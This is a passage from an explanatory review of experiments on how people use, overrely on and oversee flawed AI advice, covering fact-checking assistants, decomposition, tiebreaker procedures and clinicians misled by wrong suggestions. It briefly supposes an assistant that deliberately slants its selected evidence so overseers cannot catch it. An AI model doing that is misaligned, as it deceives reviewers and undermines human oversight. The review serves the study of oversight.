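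The difference in accuracy between recruiters using the weaker AI and those using the good one seems to have been very small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters made the right decision 72.3 percent of the time without AI, 75.4 percent with the weaker AI and 74.4 percent with the good one. The statistically significant difference was in a score that also included the recruiters' confidence, and it only just reached significance. The HBS AI Institute nevertheless calls the results "clear and striking".

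The recruiters' low accuracy without AI is also a problem for the theory. If careful professionals are right only about 72 percent of the time, their extra attention won't do much to improve on an AI that is right 85 percent of the time. Recruiters with the better AI would have been about 10 percentage points more accurate if they had accepted every recommendation. Those with the weaker AI worked harder and did about as well as the AI alone.

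It is also unclear what made the recruiters more careful. They were told that the good AI performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and that the weaker one performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that this wording mattered more than the accuracy figures, and doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. He suggests a new experiment that mixes the descriptions. If recruiters stayed attentive when a good AI came with the more modest description, employers could get the extra attention without using a worse AI.

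## Dividing the problem and showing evidence without a verdict

A person who can't answer a question may still be able to answer several smaller ones. Decomposition means splitting a judgment into parts, answering each part and then combining the answers. An adviser who suggests a good way to split the question can be useful even if the adviser's final answer is wrong.

For example, someone guesses that 500,000 students dropped out of American high schools in 1969. An adviser suggests working it out from the population. She thinks that the country had about 200 million people, that 30 percent of them were in school, that a quarter of those were in high school, and that 15 percent of high school students dropped out that year:

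200 million × 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.15 = 2.25 million

The World Almanac's figure was 2.69 million. Her first guess was too low by a factor of 5.4, but her second was low by a factor of only 1.2. She improved her estimate using only what she already knew about schools and the population.

This question comes from Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*. They gave 151 students up to five questions, either whole or broken into parts, and measured how many times too high or too low each answer was. The median student who worked by parts did worse in only one of 13 comparisons and significantly better in nine. When students estimated American tobacco production directly, 64 percent were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20 percent of those who worked by parts.

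The hardest question was how many postcards Philadelphia high school students had sent in for a radio contest. Breaking the question into parts reduced the median error from a factor of 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another, but the answers were still useless. The true number was 66.5 million, which the published paper misprinted as 66.5 billion. Other papers later repeated the misprint without correction, although it would have meant more than 10,000 handwritten cards for every resident of the metropolitan area.

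### When errors in the parts cancel

Suppose each of the four numbers in the dropout estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.5. If two are too high and two too low, the errors cancel and the answer is exactly right. If three err in one direction and one in the other, the answer is off by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25. If all four err in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 1.5⁴, or about 5.1.

If each error is equally likely to be high or low, independently of the others, the errors cancel completely in 6 of the 16 possible combinations. In 8 they leave the answer off by a factor of 2.25, and in the other 2 they all compound, leaving it off by a factor of about 5. A person whose direct guess would be off by a factor of 5 therefore risks little by dividing the problem. But someone who tends to overestimate everything will often get the worst case, because their errors don't cancel. An adviser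 who shares the judge's errors is little help for the same reason.

When a person divides one estimate by another, errors in the same direction offset each other instead of compounding. To estimate the number of families in a country, for example, she can divide the population by the average family size. If she overestimates both by 50 percent, her answer is exactly right.

Decomposition can also fail when the parts are no easier to estimate than the whole. If a direct guess would be off by a factor of only 1.3, replacing it with four guesses that are each off by a factor of 1.5 will usually make the estimate worse.

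### Where decomposition helped and where it hurt

By the 1990s, decomposition had a reputation as a safe strategy. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that it helped mainly when the answer was a very large number that people didn't know. They tested this on 280 people with ten questions. The table shows the average factor by which people were wrong.

| Question (about the US unless noted) | True answer | Direct guess | By parts |
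|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 3.71 inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
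| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition improved estimates on five of the six questions with answers in the millions or billions, but only three significantly. It worsened estimates on three of the four questions with smaller answers, significantly so on the question about Argentine immigrants.

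MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain on the large numbers as about 20-fold. They calculated this by subtracting one error factor from the other, which overstates the gain. Dividing them instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold. On the small numbers, they reported a 458 percent increase in error, which the same correction reduces to about 50 percent.

The immigration question is an example of a bad division. One part was the population of the United States, which the median participant got wrong by a factor of nearly 2. The parts were no easier to estimate than the answer, and errors in different parts were not independent. As a result, people who estimated the parts disagreed with each other far more than people who guessed the answer directly.

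Even where decomposition helped, it mostly prevented wildly wrong answers rather than producing accurate ones. Across all ten questions, 9.0 percent of the estimates built from parts were within 10 percent of the truth, compared with 10.9 percent of direct guesses. Advice had a similar effect on Schultze's students, who mainly learned the right scale from it. People who estimated by parts were also somewhat less confident, and so slightly less overconfident.

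### Checking someone else's answer by parts

In *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (1989), Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic tested decomposition on a task closer to an overseer's. They showed people a wrong answer to a numerical question and asked whether it was too high or too low. After four questions, they taught participants to divide such problems into parts, then gave them four more questions.

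Most participants learned to write usable divisions, but their accuracy rose only from 65 to 69 percent. In their abstract, the researchers call this gain "unimpressive in size", and some of it could have come from practice. A wrong belief about one of the facts in a division could also seriously bias the result.

Errors combine differently when the parts are claims that must all be true. Suppose a sentence contains three true claims, and an overseer wrongly rejects 10 percent of true claims. If her mistakes are independent, she will reject the sentence 27 percent of the time. If one of the three claims is instead false, and she misses 10 percent of false claims, she will wrongly accept the sentence only 8 percent of the time, partly because she sometimes rejects one of the true claims. So checking claim by claim can make an overseer stricter without making her better at judging each claim.

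This may partly explain a result from *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025). Participants checked complex factual statements either all at once or in steps written by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Those who worked in steps saw the AI's answer to each one, and both groups saw the same source documents. According to Jain and colleagues' summary of the work, such step-by-step displays can reduce blind overreliance but may cause underreliance.

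### An assistant that divides, searches and rates

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an assistant that divides a problem into parts and shows evidence. Its task was to check 1,918 sentences that Gemini, Google's chatbot, had written for real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had labeled each sentence accurate or inaccurate by a three-person vote.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on examples written by people. It worked in five steps:

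1. Split the sentence into factual claims.
2. Search the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. Select relevant quotes, which a program checked word for word against the search results.
4. Explain whether the quotes supported each claim.
5. Rate each claim and then the whole sentence.

The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the majority rating. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave that rating.

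The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time, compared with 75.1 percent for people recruited through Prolific who worked without the assistant. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for a majority vote of several people. Letting people decide those 280 and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, which is about 30 more correct answers than the AI gave alone.

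This arrangement depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong. By these figures, the AI made about 236 errors, roughly 125 of them on sentences that no human would have checked because the AI was confident enough.

### Evidence, verdicts and confidence

The researchers then tested whether the assistant could help people with the 280 difficult sentences, even though it was less accurate than people on them. Separate groups of about 72 raters worked with no help or with one of nine forms of help, each showing different pieces of the assistant's output. The table gives the accuracy of individual raters, which is lower than that of a majority vote.

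| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
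| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
| Two opposing cases, one for each verdict | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

(The 45 percent follows from the other averages in its row.) Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict gained the most accuracy when the AI was right and lost the most when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Raters who saw only search results and quotes gained 8 percentage points when the AI was right, with no detectable loss when it was wrong.

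Two forms not in the table, the verdict alone and the reasoning without a verdict, also helped when the AI was right. They did slightly more harm than good when it was wrong, but the difference was not significant.

The quotes probably did no harm because a wrong verdict can come with good evidence. The assistant might find the right page and misread it, while a rater who sees only the page can read it correctly. Jain and colleagues point out that they sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right, without checking whether the evidence was sound. Their experiment therefore shows that hiding a wrong verdict can protect people from it, but it doesn't test how they respond to bad evidence.

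It also doesn't directly test showing people a divided problem. The version that worked left out the list of claims, which appeared only alongside the reasoning. Dividing the problem may have helped the assistant search, but the raters saw only the results.

Raters did significantly better with evidence than without help (p = 0.023), but the researchers compared nine forms of help with no help, and the difference would not have been significant after a usual correction for that many comparisons. Evidence did significantly better than only two of the other forms, the opposing cases and the verdict with confidence. In another comparison, raters could double their hourly pay by being at least 80 percent accurate. They scored 72.4 percent with evidence and 68.9 percent without help, but the difference was not significant. The AI's wrong verdicts still misled raters who were offered the bonus.

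The pattern still fits the explanation. Raters who saw two opposing cases also avoided overreliance, but they seem to have ignored the help entirely. Their text was about twice as long as the next longest form of help, and the AI had not been trained to argue for both sides. Raters who saw only raw search results took the longest and gained almost nothing, so selecting quotes seems to have mattered.

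### What changed when the raters had practice

To combine evidence with the AI's own ratings, the researchers needed more raters for each sentence, so they ran the evidence version again and let earlier participants return. A majority vote of these raters was right on 84.5 percent of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's ratings of the other sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3 percent, significantly above the 89.3 percent with unassisted people.

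Practice may account for much of this gain. The 89.3 percent came from the first round, when the raters were new, while many of the raters behind the 91.3 percent had done the task before. In a third round with practiced raters in both groups, the combination reached 90.3 percent without help and 90.5 percent with evidence. On their own, the practiced raters had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 percent on the full set.

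The assistant's full output had also started to make practiced raters less accurate. On the 280 sentences, they were right 74.1 percent of the time without help and 70.0 percent when they saw the full output, including the confidence score. Without that score, the rest of the output had no significant effect.

The better a rater is, the more accuracy they lose by following the same assistant. Someone who is right 67 percent of the time loses 7 percentage points by copying an AI that is right 60 percent of the time, while someone who is right 74 percent of the time loses 14. An organization that tests an assistant on new reviewers and then keeps using it for a year could easily miss that this loss grows as the reviewers improve.

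The researchers also chose the 62 percent cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which may have inflated all the combined scores slightly. A current assistant would probably be unsure about fewer sentences, and about different ones.

### Whether people look at the evidence

Evidence can only help people who read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI's verdict on claims from fact-checking websites, its confidence, and two passages of evidence they could click to open. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

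Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used it less when they also had an explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed weak. People who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations and less on the evidence.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that the explanations in Warren's experiment did not increase overreliance. This need not contradict the DeepMind results, because everyone in Warren's experiment saw the AI's verdict, including the group without explanations. The experiment tested the effect of adding an explanation to a verdict, and no group saw evidence alone.

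In pilot trials, the researchers asked participants whether each claim was true. People concentrated on the evidence and often ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and set a five-minute limit to make them pay attention to the AI. But an overseer might be right to ignore the AI's verdict and read the evidence.

People check evidence less diligently when it takes more effort to reach. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants opened any of the source links in an AI's answers only 22 to 28 percent of the time. Opening a source may not be enough to catch an error, either. In a small pilot for *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), six of 21 people noticed when an AI's recommendation broke one of the user's requirements, but only one noticed when a statement contradicted its source.

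### Questions that make a part look settled

Dividing a problem might also make people look harder at the parts they have discussed and perhaps neglect the others. Zheng and colleagues found almost the opposite in their main experiment, which tested having an AI assistant ask clarifying questions about the user's preferences before it answers.

In the study, 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a group dinner. Each decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and an open preference. The assistant first asked half of the participants about their preferences in two of the three parts. Everyone then read a prepared recommendation and could accept it or ask for changes. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which contained a planted error that broke a requirement.

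Suppose a user needs a lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether she wants to install it herself, then recommend a lock that fits her preference but would take two weeks to arrive.

| Recommendations with an error | Accepted unchanged | User named the error |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 39% | 38% |
| Questions, error in a part not asked about | 43% | 37% |
| Questions, error in a part asked about | 60% | 23% |

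The differences between the last two rows were significant. Answering questions about some parts made people less critical of those parts. It doesn't seem to have drawn their attention away from the part without a question, which they checked about as well as people who had answered no questions.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the task feel finished. Participants who had answered questions spent 55 seconds reading each recommendation, while the others spent 81 seconds, and they felt less need to double-check it. They did not report trusting the assistant more in general.

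The experiment can't rule out another explanation. The parts that people had discussed also matched their stated preferences, while the remaining part followed a random choice. People may have accepted the matching parts simply because they liked them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the questions and then ignore the answers, or match people's preferences without asking about them during the task.

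The questions also had benefits, since people who answered them accepted correct recommendations more often (76 percent, compared with 61 percent) and made fewer requests based on personal taste. Questions about what a user wants differ from questions about whether an answer is right. Cognitive forcing uses the second kind to make people more critical, and Zheng and colleagues propose adding one after the recommendation. Without such a question, an overseer who has just helped an AI specify a task may be the wrong person to check the parts of the result they helped specify.

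### What the parts and the evidence leave out

A division can also leave out something important, and people are bad at noticing this. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students saw a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The full diagram had six categories, such as battery and ignition problems, and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged in each.

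Another group saw the diagram without the starting, ignition and mischief categories. Students with the full diagram had put 7.8 percent of failures under "other" and 39 percent in those three categories, so the second group should have put about 47 percent under "other". They put only about twice the original 7.8 percent there. They assigned most of the failures from the missing categories to the ones they could see, although the instructions had warned them that the list was probably incomplete.

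Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. An overseer who reviews an AI's list of risks could likewise overrate the listed risks and underestimate the total.

Dividing a text into claims can hide how the claims are connected. Suppose an AI writes that a minister resigned because an audit found missing money. If the assistant splits this into "the minister resigned" and "an audit found missing money", both claims can be true even if she resigned because she was ill. A reviewer who checks only the two claims will approve a false sentence. Similarly, two changes to a program can each be safe but cause a fault when combined.

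Selected quotes have the same weakness. The DeepMind assistant could not invent a quote, but it could stop searching too early or choose a passage that left out an important exception. The raters could not see what it had failed to find. An assistant that deliberately slanted its evidence would be even harder to catch.

An overseer who chooses the parts herself avoids depending on the AI's choice, but she may choose badly. In a comparison by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 students who made their own divisions did somewhat worse than 11 who received ready-made ones, though the difference was not significant. She could instead write her own list of parts first and then compare it with the AI's, since each list might include parts the other misses.

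## When wrong advice makes judgment worse

An AI adviser can improve a person's judgment on average and still make it worse in the cases where the AI is wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 contracts with an AI that judges 80 of them correctly. She avoids 10 mistakes by following its correct verdicts and makes 4 new ones by following its wrong verdicts. Overall, she gets 6 more contracts right than she would have alone, but she gets 4 fewer right among the 20 that the AI misjudged.

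Most of the measured benefits of flawed advice are averages over many questions. Experiments that separately analyze the questions an AI got wrong usually show that its advice made people less accurate on those questions. How much accuracy people lose depends on how well they can tell wrong advice from right and how readily they follow advice of any kind.

### Discrimination and readiness to follow advice

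In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues separate these two things with signal detection theory, which describes how people distinguish a signal from noise. In this model, each piece of advice leaves the judge with an impression of how sound it is. Right advice tends to seem sounder than wrong advice, but not always. The judge accepts any advice that seems sound enough to pass her threshold.

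Discrimination is the distance between the average impression that right advice makes and the average impression that wrong advice makes. Readiness to follow advice depends on where she sets the threshold. The researchers calculate both from the cases in which the AI contradicts the person's own answer. The hit rate is how often she then accepts right advice, and the false alarm rate is how often she accepts wrong advice:

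discrimination (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

response bias (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0. She tends to reject advice if c is positive and to accept it if c is negative.

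For example, one judge accepts 84 percent of right advice and 50 percent of wrong advice. Another accepts 50 percent of right advice and 16 percent of wrong advice. Both have a d′ of 1, so they are equally good at telling right advice from wrong, but the first is much readier to follow advice. The first will do better with a good AI, and the second will do better with a bad one.

### What people did when the AI contradicted them

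Berger and colleagues applied the model to ten existing data sets, with about 41,800 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, recognizing fake videos and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether an offender would be arrested again. The AI systems all date from 2024 or earlier and were right 77 percent of the time on average.

People adopted the AI's answer only 34 percent of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and kept their own answer 80 percent of the time when they were right and it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.4, meaning people were rather poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a c of about 0.6, meaning they were fairly reluctant to follow either.

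The researchers compared this kind of advice with a procedure in which nobody sees the AI's answer. One person and the AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person, also judging independently, breaks the tie. The table shows results for 1,000 typical cases, reconstructed from the rounded averages.

| Right final answers | Number of cases | Person alone | Person with AI advice | Person, AI and tiebreaker |
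|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right at first | 560 | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| Only the AI right at first | 210 | 0 | 71 | 149 |
| Only the person right at first | 130 | 130 | 104 | 61 |
| Both wrong at first | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 690 | 735 | 770 |

The tiebreaker procedure did better than advice in all ten data sets, by 4.5 percentage points overall. (The table gives 3.5 because it uses rounded averages.) The procedure's advantage came from the 210 cases in which only the AI was right. The tiebreakers, who had no earlier answer to defend, agreed with the AI in 71 percent of those cases.

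In the 130 cases where only the person was right, the procedure did worse than advice. With advice, the first person already had the right answer and usually kept it, while the procedure's tiebreaker had to find it again and did so only 47 percent of the time. Neither method corrected any of the 100 cases where both the person and the AI started out wrong.

The AI alone would also have scored about 770, so people who took its advice did better than they would have alone but worse than the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found the same pattern in a 2024 meta-analysis of earlier experiments and again in their 2026 analysis of generative AI.

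People in these data sets could have gotten more answers right by accepting more advice, even without becoming better at judging it. With a d′ of 0.43 and the best possible threshold, they would have accepted about 91 percent of the right advice and 82 percent of the wrong advice that contradicted them, and reached 775 right answers, only five more than the AI alone. A person who distinguishes right from wrong advice this poorly adds almost nothing to a better AI, even with the best threshold.

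The tiebreaker requires a second person in 20 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task. It also did worse than advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51 percent of the time and the AI 87 percent, so the second person's answer was little better than chance. Nobody has used the procedure in these tasks with real tiebreakers. Berger and colleagues calculated the results from answers that people had given alone, and a person who knows that a colleague and an AI disagree might answer differently.

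### How accurate an AI has to be

Advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 points when the AI was wrong. These estimates come from comparing advised and unaided people with the tiebreaker procedure. When the AI was right, the procedure beat unaided people by 15.9 points and advised people by 10.4. When the AI was wrong, the procedure fell 17.2 points below unaided people and 11.9 below advised people.

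The gain and the loss cancel when

AI accuracy × gain = (1 − AI accuracy) × loss

which gives a break-even accuracy of loss / (gain + loss), or 5.3 / 10.8. Advice therefore stopped paying when the AI was right less than about 49 percent of the time. The table's figures give 55 percent, probably because the researchers averaged the data differently for each analysis and had to infer how often people accepted advice in some of the studies. Either way, an AI that was right 77 percent of the time was well above the limit.

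This calculation counts every mistake equally. An overseer may care more about the cases where the AI is wrong, since her job is to catch its errors. By the same figures, advice is worse than no advice if one mistake on those cases matters more than about 3.5 mistakes on the others. The tiebreaker procedure loses its advantage over advice when one mistake on those cases matters as much as about three on the others.

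### An AI that is almost always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied advice far below any such limit. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people seldom write about online so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make something up, and it was wrong almost every time.

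In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, compared with 6 percent for people who could ask the model. The live model failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with wrong answers it had given earlier. In the repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 percent.

The next three experiments added payment for accuracy. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

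| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 2 without payment, the AI's answers increased people's wrong answers from about 55 to 89 percent. Roughly half of the increase came from questions people would otherwise have declined to answer, and the rest from questions they would have answered correctly. Their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a scale from 0 to 100.

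Payment made people somewhat more careful. In Study 2, they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4. In Study 3, where the screen reminded them of the payment before every question, they asked for it on 4.5 instead of 5.3. They also gave more right answers when they had AI. But payment did not clearly make them decline questions more often in Study 2, and even in Study 3 people with AI declined only 8 percent of questions.

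Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline to answer more often, but that access to AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign of this in any of the three experiments. Payment and AI seem to have separately influenced the decision to answer, and AI's influence was much larger.

Declining every question would have been a better strategy than most people's. In Study 3, people without AI lost an average of about 3 cents over the six questions, and people with AI lost about 36. The results were much the same in Study 4, where people didn't have to ask for advice because it appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines.

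The researchers argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was so bad. But the participants didn't know it was bad, since they had no feedback and the researchers had picked the questions because the model would fail on them. Someone who has found chatbots reliable about films might reasonably trust one here, and Collins objected on these grounds to calling such behavior anchoring bias. But reasonable trust explains the accepted answers better than it explains the losses when payment was involved, because people who were unsure of the AI could decline.

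Step 3.5 Flash is also not representative of the best models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got the other questions right, though all three failed the hardest one, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right. If they do, they will often be better off, but they will also stop marking the questions nobody knows the answer to. That could be a serious loss for an organization that relies on reviewers to report when they don't know enough to judge.

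The experiments also don't show why people stopped declining to answer. They may have trusted the AI, or felt that giving an answer was less risky once they had one in front of them. A fluent answer might also have led them to stop looking for reasons for doubt too early.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over part of a task, for example by using a calculator, and keeps thinking about the rest.

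In one study, participants were given seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. It had hidden instructions to give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation.

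In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a laboratory. Those without AI solved 45.8 percent of them. Those who could consult an AI solved 71.0 percent of the puzzles on which it would give the right answer and 31.5 percent of those on which it would give the wrong one. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed right advice 93 percent of the time and wrong advice 80 percent of the time.

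The average of 71.0 and 31.5 is 51.3, so people whose AI was wrong half the time still did better than people without AI. They were also more confident (77 percent compared with 65 percent), and those who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident.

The 80 percent figure exaggerates the AI's influence. More than half of the answers people gave without AI were wrong, and the AI's wrong answer was the one that comes to mind most easily, so some participants must have agreed with it because they had made the same mistake. The experiment also didn't record how people reasoned, so it can't show that they accepted the advice without scrutiny. Someone could read the explanation carefully and still find it convincing.

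In the second experiment, people with a 30-second limit solved fewer puzzles, with or without AI. Those who used the AI at least twice still solved 71 percent of puzzles when its advice was right, but only 12 percent when it was wrong.

The third experiment tested a remedy. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20 percent in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right advice, 92 percent compared with 88 percent.

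In the signal detection model, their discrimination improved from about 0.3 to 1.2, while their readiness to follow advice hardly changed. These values aren't directly comparable with those from Berger's data, because they also include cases in which the person and the AI agreed. So people can learn to tell right advice from wrong, at least on puzzles they can solve. But wrong advice still made them less accurate. People with payment and feedback were right 64 percent of the time on one puzzle that everyone had to do without AI, compared with 46 percent on puzzles where the AI was wrong.

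The experiment doesn't show whether payment or feedback did more, since the same people got both. The difference matters for oversight because paying reviewers for accuracy requires that someone eventually find out who was right, while giving them immediate feedback requires already having the right answers.

### Clinicians with wrong advice

Doctors can check advice against more knowledge than people answering questions about films can. The newest randomized experiment is also the best at separating the effect of wrong advice from mistakes that doctors would have made anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 13 Spanish family doctors questioned 260 simulated patients by voice. In some consultations, an AI listened and showed the doctor possible diagnoses.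 In the others, it produced the same kind of suggestions, but the doctor couldn't see them.

| | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis among the doctor's top three | 65% | 75% |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's, when the AI was right | 64% | 82% |
| Doctor's first diagnosis matched the AI's, when the AI was wrong | 40% | 57% |

The improvement in the first row was significant. In the last row, doctors who never saw the AI's wrong suggestion still gave the same wrong diagnosis 40 percent of the time. Without that comparison, all 57 percent would have seemed to be the AI's effect.

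Showing doctors the AI's suggestions increased their agreement with it by 18 points when it was right and 17 points when it was wrong. This suggests that the doctors became more willing to give the AI's answer without being able to tell when it was wrong. The evidence is weak, because only 98 consultations involved a wrong suggestion and the increase on those was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). At least one author is also affiliated with the company that makes the AI.

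The assistant seemed to help doctors most on the hardest cases and hurt them slightly on the easiest, but chance alone would produce some of that pattern. The researchers defined a case as hard when doctors without AI did badly on it, then compared the AI group with those same doctors.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes a study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from laypeople to family doctors, judged skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. The explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21 percent when it was wrong. If those are percentage points, the AI has to be right at least 62 percent of the time for the explanations to improve laypeople's accuracy overall. Experience seems to protect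 doctors from wrong advice to some extent.

The doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. Orson Xu, who led the study, says that experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, while less experienced users can come to treat it as part of the evidence. But even doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

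Training in the use of AI may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70 percent consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

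Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations and scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations given to the other half, who scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not whether it is worse than no advice.

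An older experiment produced even larger differences. As *Augmentation or erosion?* reports, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. Inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that readers would trust the system before it began to fail.

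Comparing people's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong can overstate the harm of wrong advice if the errors are the AI's own rather than planted by researchers. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5 percent of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0 percent when it didn't, but the cases an AI gets wrong may be harder for people too. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, raters were about 10 percentage points less accurate on the sentences the AI got wrong, even when they saw none of its output.

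Clinicians also vary a good deal in how much they follow an AI. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, found that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although on average they trusted wrong recommendations less than correct ones. It contrasts this result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on the AI but relied on it more when its advice was correct than when it was wrong.

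Explanations don't reliably solve the problem. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. They think getting users to verify the advice themselves is more promising.

### Why flawed advice succeeds in some experiments and fails in others

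The results depend heavily on how often the experimenters made the AI wrong. Its error rate was close to 100 percent for the film questions, about 50 percent for Shaw and Nave's puzzles and 23 percent in Berger's data. On average, people did much worse with the AI's advice in the film experiments and better in the others, although wrong advice did harm in all of them.

Much of this difference disappears when we compare break-even accuracy. The table uses the formula above, with gains and losses in percentage points relative to people without AI.

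| | Gain when AI right | Loss when AI wrong | Break-even AI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berger's ten data sets | 5.5 | 5.3 | 49% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 25.2 | 14.3 | 36% |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, no payment or feedback | 26.1 | 11.7 | 31% |
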